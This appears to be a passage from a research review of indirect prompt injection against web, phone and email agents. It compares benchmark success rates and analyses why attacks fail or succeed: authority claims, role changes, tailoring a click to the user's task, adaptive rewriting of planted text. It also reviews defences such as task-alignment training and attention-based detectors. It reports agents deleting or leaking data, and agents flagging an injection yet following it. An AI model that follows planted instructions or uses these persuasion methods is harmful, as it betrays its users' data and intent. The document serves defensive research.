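Rashidi argues that the injection success rate against Haiku would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use its tools in every scenario. The 11 runs in which Haiku did use its tools suggest otherwise, because the injection failed in all of them. If Haiku followed planted text as often as GPT-4o-mini did after reading it, that would happen about once in 180,000 sets of 11 runs. Haiku's true rate could still be well above zero, since no successes in 11 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 26%.

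### Text that web and phone agents never reach

A benchmark can understate an agent's vulnerability to injected instructions if the agent never reads them. In WASP, a test of web agents, one user task is to post a fixed comment on a software issue whose description contains the injected text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment without reading the description, and substitutes a task in which the right comment depends on the description. The revised test also makes the attacks less conspicuous, so a higher attack success rate could result from either change.

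*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that operate Android phones on 142 tasks. Between 12 and 53 runs per agent ended before the agent reached the planted text. The paper's success rates exclude these runs and count partly completed attacks as successes. They range from 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro down to 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating phones. As shares of all 142 tasks, the rates are 61% and 25%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 1.7 times MAI-UI-8B's when those runs are excluded and 2.4 times across all tasks, so a good part of the gap across all tasks comes from runs in which the small model never reached the planted text.

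Chen and colleagues say the specialised agents' rates are lower largely because these agents often can't get through the task. But the published rates already exclude runs that never reached the text, so failure to reach it can't explain the 1.7-fold gap. The small model may have been more cautious or worse at carrying out the requested actions, or it may have reached the text mainly in tasks where attacks were weaker.

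*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more directly, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. It ran the same 50 tasks twice, first starting the agent on the page with the planted text, then starting it at the beginning of the task so that it had to reach the page itself. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when it started on the page and 50% when it started at the beginning. For OpenAI's Operator, with every request for confirmation approved, the rates were 94% and 42%.

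Navigation explains only part of these drops. Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks because attacks on them had worked best, so attacks would tend to succeed less often on a second run anyway. They also inspected each run by hand. In the 25 failed attacks on Claude, the agent didn't find the page in 15, attempted the attacker's goal but didn't complete it in seven, and ignored the text in three. Operator ignored the text in 16 of the 29 failed attacks on it, so poor navigation explains less of its lower attack success rate.

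### Requests that the agent tries and fails to complete

The same benchmark gives the clearest evidence that actions with more steps fail more often. Liao and colleagues measured how often an agent attempted the attacker's goal and how often it achieved it. The table shows both rates for GPT-4o across three websites, with the agent starting on the page that contained the planted text. They ran each scenario three times and counted it as a success if at least one run succeeded.

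| Attacker's goal | Shared drive: attempted / achieved | Forum: attempted / achieved | Chat: attempted / achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 73% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 30% |
| Alter or delete data | 94% / 91% | 95% / 90% | 98% / 95% |
| Disrupt the computer | 80% / 43% | 87% / 53% | 100% / 58% |

Deleting a file can take a single command. To steal one, the agent has to find it, copy its contents and send them out through a website. No agent in the main test managed this through the shared drive or the forum. Some thefts succeeded through chat, where the last step is easier.

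GPT-4o attempted data theft almost as often as deletion (88% against 95%), but its completion rates were 0% for theft and 90% for deletion. The completion rates alone would therefore exaggerate how much more willing it was to delete data than to leak it. A language model judged the attempts and scripts checked the results, so the gap between attempts and completions may be somewhat off, but a lenient judge could hardly account for such a large gap for theft and such a small one for deletion. Wei and colleagues found the reverse order for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often leaked data but never destroyed anything. The models and software differ, but part of the reversal may be because leaking data was much harder in one test than in the other.

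*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) varies whether the agent can reach the attacker's goal on the current page, after one navigation, or only after several, because an agent may appear to resist an instruction that is just too much work to carry out.

Even when an injected email triggers a tool call, the call may have the wrong arguments. Going by Hashmi and colleagues' combined figures for both phases of the LLMail-Inject contest, only 42% of the tool calls triggered by undetected emails had both the right recipient and the right content. Another 42% had the wrong content and 16% the wrong address. The share of fully correct calls was higher for emails that the defences caught, at 63% in the first phase, according to counts from Abdelnabi and colleagues. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be conveying the arguments without being detected.

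An extra step did not always make the contest harder. The most complex level required the assistant to find a figure in another email and send it. Fewer teams solved it against Phi-3, the smaller of the two models, but against GPT-4o-mini success was lowest on the simplest level, where the assistant had only two emails to summarise.

### Where 127 failed attacks stopped

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) made 480 attempts to attack email agents built on six models, and 353 succeeded. They examined the other 127 by hand and sorted them by cause of failure.

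| What stopped the attack | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model doubted or ignored what the planted text claimed | 27 |
| The model considered the claim but did not accept it as a reason for the action | 21 |
| The model refused | 16 |
| The action needed the user's confirmation or further authorisation | 12 |
| The agent completed only part of the action | 16 |
| The agent used the wrong tool or arguments | 9 |
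| The tool or permission was unavailable | 7 |
| The software failed | 5 |
| The outcome did not meet the test for success | 14 |

Incomplete actions, wrong calls and software failures account for 30 of the 127 runs, or 24%. The 14 runs in the last row are hard to classify because they could be execution failures or cases where the agent did something else.

These figures also give a rough value for the last factor in the product. If each run had only the one obstacle listed, 383 runs reached the point of carrying out the action, and 353 of those (92%) succeeded. Counting the 14 unclear runs as failures lowers this to 89%. An agent that had accepted the request and had permission to act therefore usually completed the action. The list has no row for unread emails. It also pools several kinds of goal, so we can't tell from it whether sending a message fails more often than changing a mailbox.

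Attacks on newer models are less likely to fail because the model is incapable of carrying them out. In the 50 tasks that Liao and colleagues ran from the beginning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the page or complete the attacker's goal in 22, and Claude Opus 4 in 17. Opus 4.5 failed this way in three of 46 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in none. The attack success rate rose to 83% with Opus 4.5 and fell back to 50% with Opus 4.6, which recognised the injection in all 25 attacks that failed.

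An agent that navigates well can still miss planted text if its task doesn't lead there. The tasks in that test send the agent to the page containing the text, but even a very capable agent has no reason to open the contact list when asked about this week's meetings.

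## How plausible the action looks within the user's task

An injected instruction succeeds only if the agent reads it, can carry it out, and treats it as part of the user's task. The hypothesis is that, for a given tool, attacks succeed more often when the requested action is closer to what that task requires.

### One tool in two tasks

Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to email an outside address. If the user has said "reply to urgent messages", the agent is already likely to call its send_email tool, so one more email hardly stands out. If the user has instead asked "what meetings do I have?", the task doesn't require any email. The tool and the harm are the same in both cases, but the hypothesis predicts that the injection will succeed more often in the first.

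Plausibility also depends on the arguments of the tool call. In the reply task, the user wants an email sent to the person who wrote the urgent message, not to a stranger.

The cleanest test would keep the planted request and its location the same and change only the user's task. The action would then have the same consequences in every run, so learned hesitation should affect every run about equally. Changing the target action instead is a weaker test, because actions that fit a task badly are often more harmful too. The public competition described earlier can't show how much plausibility matters, since all its target actions were related to the user's task. Dziemian and colleagues leave varying that relation to future work.

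### Requests that use what the user left open

Dingeto and Leeney classify attacks by how they relate to the user's instructions. Three of their five types exploit something the user left open, and alter a step the agent was going to take anyway. In the first, a user might ask for replies to urgent messages without saying where to send them, and the planted text supplies a different recipient. In the second, the user names the recipient but not the wording, and the planted text supplies a phrase to include. In the third, the user wants a summary, and the planted text supplies a link, which the agent passes on in its answer.

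Success rates differed among the three types. The table shows how often attacks at least partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in a sample of 96 scenarios.

| What the planted text supplies | Scenarios | One try | Up to three tries, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the agent's answer | 40 | 80% | 90% |
| Words in a message the user asked for | 34 | 47% | 82% |
| A different recipient for such a message | 22 | 23% | 45% |

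The one-try rate for recipients has a 95% interval of about 10% to 43%, well below the rate for links. The order fits the hypothesis, since copying a link from a document into its summary is ordinary, while replying to someone other than the sender is unusual. But the order also matches the likely harm, because passing on a link is an answer-only goal, while a message to the wrong address may give a stranger private information. A model that had learned to be careful with recipients would produce the same order.

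The other two types involve an action the user has expressly ruled out. In one example, the user wants a new description on a Jira ticket and tells the agent to change no other field, but the planted instruction is to lower the priority as well. In the other, the user wants a summary of some tickets and forbids comments, but the planted instruction is to add a short comment. Dingeto and Leeney report success rates of 0% to 2% for changing the extra field and 0% for using the extra tool, across all eight models.

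These rates are better evidence for the effect of a prohibition than for the effect of plausibility. Changing a ticket's priority while editing its description is fairly natural, and so is leaving a comment after reviewing a ticket, so the hypothesis would predict a fair number of successes if the user hadn't forbidden these actions. The prohibition may work by making them implausible, since a forbidden action arguably can't be a natural step in the task. But a model could also get these cases right just by checking each call against the user's list of forbidden tools and fields, without any sense of what the task requires. Running the same requests without the prohibition would distinguish the two explanations, but Dingeto and Leeney report no such runs.

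The contrast between the two groups is also less reliable than it looks. The benchmark's 215 scenarios all belong to the three successful types (92 with links, 81 with wording and 42 with recipients), so the 0% to 2% rate for the two forbidden types is given without a number of cases. The filter on Haiku described earlier also raises the rates for the successful types, and it would have removed nearly every scenario of a type that almost never succeeds.

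A prohibition seems to protect only against the actions it names. In one link scenario, the user asks for a summary of the week's calendar and tells the agent not to modify events or send email, but the planted link requires neither. In one recipient scenario, the user forbids replies to messages that aren't urgent, and the planted email says it is urgent.

### Five requests that never worked

Rashidi proposes a version of the hypothesis based on semantic distance, the gap between the action the attacker requests and what the user's task would normally produce. The idea comes from the experiment on the position of planted text, where GPT-4o-mini never did what the attacker wanted in five of the 20 scenarios. In one of the five, the user wanted a thank-you email to the team, and the planted text asked for a hidden copy to an outsider. In another, the user wanted old drafts deleted, and the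 planted text asked for the deletion of an executive's emails. Rashidi contrasts these with a successful attack in which the user wanted a financial report summarised and the planted text asked the agent to send the data to a supposed regulator. Forwarding the report is a small addition to the agent's existing task of retrieving and summarising it.

The same paper also attributes these five failures to safety training suppressing destructive and high-privilege actions. This learned hesitation is a different explanation from semantic distance, which concerns how plausible the action looks. Deleting an executive's emails is both destructive and unrelated to tidying up one's own drafts, so the failure of that attack is consistent with both explanations.

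Some scenarios fit the idea of distance poorly. An agent writing a thank-you email was going to send an email anyway, so a hidden copy only adds an argument to an expected call. Another scenario also asked for a hidden copy to an outsider, on an email to a client, and that attack worked at two positions. The calendar attack described earlier also worked, although answering a question about the week's meetings doesn't require sending an email. Rashidi assessed distance without a scale and after the results were in, and it is easy to find distance in a request once it is known to have failed.

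Two of the five scenarios, including the one about old drafts, are even weaker evidence. When the planted text was set to appear in the first tool result, the agent called no tools in these two scenarios, so it never read the text. In a later run with a shorter turn limit, it did use its tools in the drafts scenario, and the attack failed again.

Rashidi acknowledges that the scenarios do not control for semantic distance, so the differences between categories partly reflect task design. The file scenarios, for example, have the agent retrieve a document, which makes a request to forward it look natural. A higher success rate for files may therefore be due to these pairings of task and request rather than to file tools themselves.

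Rashidi also distinguishes rejecting a planted request as illegitimate from ignoring it as irrelevant, but the paper's counts of tool calls can't separate the two. The paper's example of a deliberate rejection is a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 finished a permissions audit and reported that no action was needed, without mentioning the planted request. An agent that ignored the request as irrelevant would have behaved the same way.

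### The same request in four wordings

How plausible an action looks may depend on how the request is worded as well as on the action. Rashidi tested this by writing each of the 20 requests in four ways: as a plain instruction, as a step that would make the answer more complete, with a claim of authority, and with a new role for the agent. The user's task, the tool, the attacker's target and the position stayed the same.

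| Wording | Successes in 20 scenarios | Success among runs that read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 5 (25%) | 28% |
| Benefit to the user | 11 (55%) | 58% |
| Claim of authority | 12 (60%) | 67% |
| New role for the agent | 15 (75%) | 79% |

Rashidi compared each of the other wordings with the claim of authority and found no statistically significant difference. The plain instruction came closest, with p = 0.054. Rashidi did not compare the least and most successful wordings, which had 5 and 15 successes. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.004 for that difference, or about 0.02 after correction for the six possible pairs. Wording therefore probably mattered for this model, although 20 scenarios are too few to tell how much.

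Only the wording about a more complete answer bears closely on plausibility, because it presents the action as part of the user's task. It succeeded in 11 scenarios, compared with 5 for the plain instruction (p ≈ 0.1). The claim of authority and the new role instead give the agent a reason to set the task aside. Their success suggests that a request can succeed without looking like a natural step in the task, at least against a small model from 2024.

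In the calendar scenarios, the plain instruction never worked, but a claim of authority worked in three of the four. In the deletion scenarios, a claim of authority did no better than the plain instruction. Perhaps a request needs a stronger pretext when it has little to do with the user's task, but four scenarios per category are too few to tell.

### A click that seems to serve the task

None of Rashidi's wordings referred to the details of the user's request. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of adding such details in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They used copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with 18 ordinary user tasks and 35 planted texts per task. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to an outside site. Across six models, agents clicked in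 948 of 3,780 runs (25%), with rates from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

For two of the tasks, Korgul and colleagues rewrote at most 20% of each planted text so that it referred to what the user wanted. In the calendar task, for instance, the click now appeared to lead to the meeting's details instead of just to some content. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 in the calendar task and from 14 to 35 in a food-delivery task, out of 210 in each case.

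This is close to a test of plausibility alone, because the user's task, the requested click and its real consequences stayed the same while the apparent connection between the click and the task changed. A single click also looks harmless, so hesitation complicates the result less than it would with sending or deleting. But there was no control in which the planted text became equally specific about something irrelevant, so some of the increase could be due to the specific wording itself.

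The effect was uneven across models, as the number of successes in 35 attacks shows.

| Model | Calendar: generic / tailored | Food delivery: generic / tailored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 / 6 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 / 5 | 0 / 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 / 3 | 3 / 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 15 | 8 / 7 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 / 8 | 2 / 8 |

Tailoring raised the number of successful attacks for every model in the calendar task, but for only three of six in the food-delivery task. GPT-5's results barely changed in either, so plausibility may matter less for models that are harder to attack. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from this small sample. They also describe the two tasks as the benchmark's most vulnerable, but the generic success rates were 3% and 7%, compared with an average of 25% over all tasks. It is therefore unclear how they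 chose the tasks, and tailoring might have less effect in others.

Whether the planted element was a button or a link mattered at least as much. In a paired test on one email task, with the same target site, agents clicked planted buttons in 46% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, and planted links in 6% to 9%. A button may look more like part of the website the agent has to use, whereas a link can be just part of a message. If so, how plausible an action looks depends on the page as well as the request.

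Location had a large effect too. In another test, the user wanted to know whether a job candidate could work in the EU, and Korgul and colleagues planted instructions in four places on the copy of LinkedIn. Averaged over three open models, attacks succeeded 52% of the time in the About section of the candidate's profile, 29% in the recommendations, 9% in the candidate's post in the main feed and 4% in an unrelated post there. The user's instructions sent the agent through the feed to the profile, so the low rates in the feed probably had little to do with agents failing to reach the text. Agents seem to have been more likely to follow planted instructions where they expected to find the answer. When the user told them to look in the About section, the rate there rose to 59% and the other three rates fell.

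Planted texts that openly broke with the task by telling the agent to ignore its instructions worked least well. They succeeded in 110 of 756 runs (15%), while three of the other four methods of manipulation succeeded in about 30%. Rashidi's injected text, which claimed authority and also declared earlier instructions void, did much better against GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the difference would make sense if developers have trained newer models to resist open attempts to take over.

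### Training an agent to check its actions against the task

If attacks succeed by making an action look like part of the user's task, one defence is to check whether it is. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this before each tool call. Their method, RETA, teaches the model to write a short piece of reasoning that first identifies anything in the latest tool result meant to redirect it, then checks that its planned calls follow from the user's task alone. Attackers can't change what the user asked for, so the check has a fixed reference however they reword a planted request.

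Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes planted texts against an undefended agent and earns rewards for succeeding and for using new strategies. Without the reward for new strategies, it tends to repeat whatever worked first. In the second stage, the defending model practises on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's request, for completing the user's task and for doing the two-part check.

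He and colleagues tested two small models against six kinds of adaptive attack, each on 40 AgentDojo cases chosen because they were vulnerable without a defence, for 240 results per model. With RETA, successful attacks fell from 77 to 7 (2.9%) for Qwen3-4B and from 34 to 9 (3.75%) for Llama-3.1-8B. The most effective attack still succeeded in 3 of 40 cases against Qwen, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%. With MetaSecAlign, an earlier training defence, 30 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 12 against Llama, so RETA's advantage is clear only for Qwen.

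With RETA's extra security, Qwen completed the user's task less often than with MetaSecAlign. The rates were 56% and 69% under adaptive attack, and 61% and 65% without any attack.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from comparing actions with the task. In an early experiment, He and colleagues added this reasoning to ordinary training on examples. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, but that of the strongest adaptive attack fell only from 40% to 27.5% (16 cases to 11). Training on varied attacks, without the reasoning or the combined rewards, lowered the adaptive rate to 17.5%, and the full method lowered it to 7.5%. The variety of attacks in training may therefore have contributed as much as comparing actions with the task.

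In the remaining failures, the model either correctly described a request as untrusted but carried it out anyway, or rejected information that the task needed. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice has to take the amount and account number from it, and can't do so if it distrusts everything in the document.

### Detecting instructions that conflict with the task

A separate detector, rather than the agent, can check whether an instruction fits the user's task. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AlignSentinel* that many legitimate tool results contain instructions. A grammar checker may return advice to shorten a sentence, and a detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block it. AlignSentinel therefore sorts tool results into those whose instructions conflict with the user's task, those whose instructions support it, and those with no instructions.

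The detector uses the attention weights of the agent's own model, which record how strongly the model draws on one piece of text while processing another. When a tool result contains a conflicting instruction, the model tends to draw less on the user's request while processing it. A small classifier learns this pattern from labelled examples.

The better version of the AlignSentinel classifier was tested on a benchmark that GPT-4o wrote for the purpose, covering 80 kinds of agent. It missed 2% to 3% of conflicting instructions in tool results and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. GPT-4o wrote the conflicting and supporting instructions separately, so the classifier might partly have learned how each kind is written. This is less of a worry because it also made almost no errors on the tool-use cases in IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers. The AlignSentinel paper reports that an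 attack optimised against the classifier slightly raised the share of missed instructions but also made the planted instructions much less effective.

Dingeto and Leeney had less success when they gave a small classifier both the user's request and the tool result. At first, it caught every attack in the test set with no false alarms. But when they paired harmless tool results with requests from attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of these pairs, because it had learned to recognise which requests came from the attack set. After they removed this shortcut, the classifier ignored the request altogether. A very low error rate is therefore not enough to show that a detector compares anything with the user's task.

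### When the harmful action fits

All of these checks are weak against harmful actions that fit the user's task. AlignSentinel defines a conflicting instruction as one that tries to override the task. If the user wants replies to urgent messages, an urgent email with an instruction to send the reply to another address doesn't override that task, so under this definition the instruction could count as supporting. The benchmark's supporting instructions are all safe or helpful, so the low error rates don't cover this case.

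RETA has a stricter rule, which requires the planned call to follow from the user's task independently of any instruction in the tool results. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the change of address, which comes only from the email. But the invoice details in the earlier example also come only from the document. The agent has to accept some outside details to pay the invoice, and an attacker can try to make a harmful detail look like one of those. He et al. report success rates by attack type, not by how well the target action fits the task, so the rate for requests that fit could be higher than their low averages.

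Detectors that ignore the task avoid this problem, but they can miss planted text that lacks the features they look for. The classifier that Dingeto and Leeney eventually adopted reads only the tool result and looks for features common in planted text. On four services not seen in training, it caught 75 of 76 texts that tried to change a recipient. It caught 99% of all planted texts written by the same two models as its training data, but 86% and 90% of those written by two other models. A study by He and colleagues found that existing defences, most of which rely on such features or on changes in the agent's behaviour, did much worse when attackers could adapt. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 22% with fixed texts and 42% with adaptive ones, though some of that rise is due to running the adaptive attacks only on vulnerable cases.

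Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that fit with the task is only part of what makes an action secure. Their framework has four conditions. The agent must pursue an objective that the user authorised, and each action must serve that objective. The instruction behind the action must come from an authorised source, and information must flow only where permissions allow. In their example, identically worded requests to delete a particular file can be legitimate cleaning up or sabotage, depending on who made them and why.

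In the urgent email example, replying is an authorised objective, and a reply to the new address may well appear to serve it. A check for plausibility alone would miss the problem with the source of the instruction, which is that a stranger chose the address. It would also miss a problem with information flow if the reply contained something the stranger shouldn't see.

Applying the framework requires knowing which text caused the agent to act. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal function that real defences can only approximate, because the cause has to be inferred from the model's workings. Software can avoid this problem for some tool arguments. A rule that lets the agent reply only to the original sender would block the change of address, however reasonable it looked. It would not stop the sender from supplying some of the words in the reply, which worked about twice as often as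 the change of address with Haiku.

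## Learned hesitation before consequential actions

A planted request can look like a natural part of the user's task and still fail because the model has learned to hesitate before taking the requested action. This hesitation could explain why two requests in the same email succeed at very different rates, but its effect is difficult to measure because training also teaches models to distrust text in tool results.

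### Four kinds of training

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied refusals in conversation, where the model can decide from the conversation alone. An agent may be partway through a task before it finds out who owns the file it is about to delete, so the wording of a request is a poor guide to the harm it could cause.

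Developers can also reward a model for asking before it buys, deletes or sends something. The model then asks no matter who requested the action. Models differ in how often they ask. When coding agents received incomplete instructions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Claude Haiku asked the user in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the software around it, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The software made a larger difference for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking an explicit option.

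Another approach is to teach the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI ranks the provider's system message first, then messages from the application developer, then those from the user, and finally tool results. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this order. In each training task, a high-priority message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacking model writes a lower-priority message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break it. The attacking model tests drafts on GPT-5-Mini and revises them. A short program then checks the response, and GPT-5-Mini earns a reward if it kept the rule.

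After this training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of the prompt injections in a fixed set from OpenAI's internal tests, up from 44%. Those attacks are meant to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. The rule-keeping tasks used in training involve no such actions, so the improvement probably comes from ranking sources, not from caution about email. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. People who could revise their attacks still got the model to break the rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training.

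The ranking doesn't block injected requests that conflict with nothing ranked above them. Formally, the model starts with all possible responses and goes through the instructions from highest to lowest priority. At each step it keeps only the responses that satisfy the instruction, but it ignores any instruction that would leave none. An agent can both summarise an inbox and add a calendar entry, so under this rule it follows a planted calendar request unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. This fits Dingeto and Leeney's finding that attacks almost never worked when the user had expressly ruled out the action.

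Developers can also train a model on example injections. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that this can make a model harder to attack without noticeably worsening its performance on other tasks. They don't consider it sufficient, because no training set can cover every possible attack. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

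A model that has only learned to rank sources should resist a planted request for a misleading summary about as well as a planted request to delete a file, since both come from a tool result. A model that has learned to hesitate before consequential actions should resist the deletion request much more than the summary request. Training on example injections could produce either pattern, depending on which actions the examples request.

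### Answer-only and state-changing goals in BrowseSafe++

Some earlier results, such as the rarity of successful attacks on AgentDojo's most sensitive goals, are consistent with models hesitating before consequential actions, but those goals may also have been a poor match for the user's task. BrowseSafe++ allows a broader comparison. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, each with a web page, a user's request and an attacker's goal. They started with the benchmark's own injections, most of which come from real websites.

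Chen and colleagues then allowed up to 64 tries per task. After each failure, one model diagnosed what had gone wrong and another revised the planted text. The second model could change the text's wording, format and position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The test environment reset to the same state before every try. A language model checked whether the agent's answer met any conditions set for it, and software checked for changes to files, messages and settings.

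| Model | All tasks | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.81% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.55% | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.02% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.41% | 97.00% | 91.41% |

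The percentages imply 700 answer-only tasks and 291 state-changing ones. The other 33 probably required both.

Against Sonnet 5, answer-only attacks succeeded about five times as often as state-changing ones, while against Kimi K2 the two rates were nearly equal. Every model had the same tasks and tools, so the tools can't explain why the gap varies. Unless the attacker adapted better to some models, the models respond differently, most likely because of their training. The models' age doesn't explain the difference, since Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026 and state-changing attacks still succeeded against it 82% of the time.

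The gap for Kimi K2 is small partly because almost every attack on it eventually worked, so the two rates could not differ much. If all 64 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, Kimi K2's rates would correspond to 5.3% per try for answer-only goals and 3.8% for state-changing ones, a ratio of 1.4. For Sonnet 5, the figures would be 0.81% and 0.13%, a ratio of about 6. The tries weren't independent, so these figures are rough, but the high success rates against Kimi K2 don't seem to explain most of the difference between the two models' gaps.

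### More steps or more caution

Lack of ability can't be the main reason state-changing goals fail more often here, even though they may need more correct steps, as data theft did in RedTeamCUA. State-changing attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, and Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are hardly less able to send a message or edit a file.

General suspicion alone could produce both Sonnet 5's wide gap between answer-only and state-changing attacks and Kimi K2's narrow one. Each extra step gives a suspicious model another chance to stop, even if it has no special caution about changing things. Suppose that an answer-only attack has to overcome the model's suspicion once, and a state-changing attack three times, independently. The state-changing success rate would then be the cube of the answer-only rate. For Sonnet 5, that is 0.4057³, or 6.7%, close to the measured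 7.9%. The predictions for Haiku 4.5 (64%), DeepSeek V3.1 (91%) and Kimi K2 (91%) are also within about four points of the measured rates. However, three is a number that fits these models, not a count of real steps.

GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this pattern. State-changing attacks against it succeeded only 29% of the time, while the cube predicts 54%. The rates for the two Gemini models are also below the predicted values, by 7 and 12 points. GPT-5.5 is therefore better evidence of hesitation about actions than Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5's two rates differ by a larger factor.

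A test with a separate detector also shows that an obstacle to injections in general can widen the gap between answer-only and state-changing attacks. Chen and colleagues put a small detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked any page it flagged. The detector checks only whether a page contains an injection, not how consequential the requested action is. Yet it cut the success rate of state-changing attacks from 82.1% to 66.7%, and that of answer-only attacks only from 98.0% to 91.3%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 25, though injections that request actions may also be easier to detect. The detector also flagged 7% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 98% to 91%.

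Failed attacks differ in how far they get. An agent that calls the right tool with an incomplete argument has gone further than one that never tries. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates these cases on AgentDojo with a second count that includes attempts with wrong or missing arguments. In trials with its default prompt, no attack succeeded, but agents often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. A success rate of zero can therefore include agents that were waiting for details and might have gone ahead if the planted text had supplied them.

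### Recognising an attack without resisting it

A model can hesitate without recognising an attack, since it can decline to delete a file without suspecting anyone. Recognition doesn't guarantee hesitation either. As described earlier, of the BrowseSafe++ injections that models followed, they flagged 74.15% in a separate test.

This result is weaker evidence about hesitation than it looks. The prompt for the ordinary task, unlike the one in the 64-try test, included an instruction not to pause for confirmation, which discouraged hesitation. The judging model also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone or format that only the injection had requested, and few models would have reason to hesitate over that. Some models also often flag clean pages. Haiku 4.5 flagged 69% of them in the same format, so many of its flags can't reflect real recognition.

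Sonnet 5 both flagged the injection and followed it on 19.74% of pages, compared with 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. But Sonnet 5 was also the hardest model to attack over 64 tries. It may go along with small parts of an injection more readily than with an attacker's whole goal.

Experiments on models' internal activity suggest why recognizing a problem may not make a model more cautious. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models scenarios in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy. They altered each model's internal activity in a direction that reliably pushed its explicit verdict on the call towards "block". This weakened the model's preference for the forbidden call only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally strong change in a direction derived from the choice of tool itself. Information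 about whether the call was allowed was still present when the model chose, but the verdict had little control over the choice. The experiment scored a fixed list of possible calls instead of letting the agents run, and it tested policy violations rather than injected instructions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar separation for attacks in the user's own message. A simple classifier could detect an attack from activity in the model's first layer, but the researchers had to replace activity in much later layers to make a complying model resist. The evidence for indirect injection is weak because the replacement worked 43.3% of the time, the same rate as random noise of the same size.

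### The same action requested by the user and by planted text

Researchers could isolate hesitation by testing the same action with the same arguments, requested once by the user and once by planted text. They would need to do this for both a minor action and a serious one. The figures below are invented.

| Who requests the action | Calendar entry | File deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 98% carried out | 90% carried out |
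| Planted text | 45% carried out | 5% carried out |

When the user makes the request, the source is trustworthy and the action is part of the task. The drop from 98% to 90% therefore measures hesitation about deletion itself, provided the agent is equally able to perform either action. The drop from 45% to 5% is much larger, perhaps because the deletion fits the task badly, or because the model is cautious about serious actions only when the source is doubtful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test a user task in which both actions were equally natural.

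Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, made a similar comparison without planted text. Ten models judged proposed actions in pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, the same calendar edit followed a request either to move a meeting or to check for conflicts. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the rate at which models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made little difference.

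The models responded more to whether the user had asked for an action than to what the action would do. The figures for consequences are less reliable because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way.

How models judge a proposed action may also poorly predict what they do when carrying one out. When the same models had to complete the tasks with tools, they all asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgements but only 4.2% of runs with tools. The prompt in those runs neither mentioned permission nor showed the proposed action, so the results don't show which change mattered. Tests of instruction ranking have a related weakness. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that the tool tasks in IHEval supply ready-made tool calls, so the model never has to choose whether to act.

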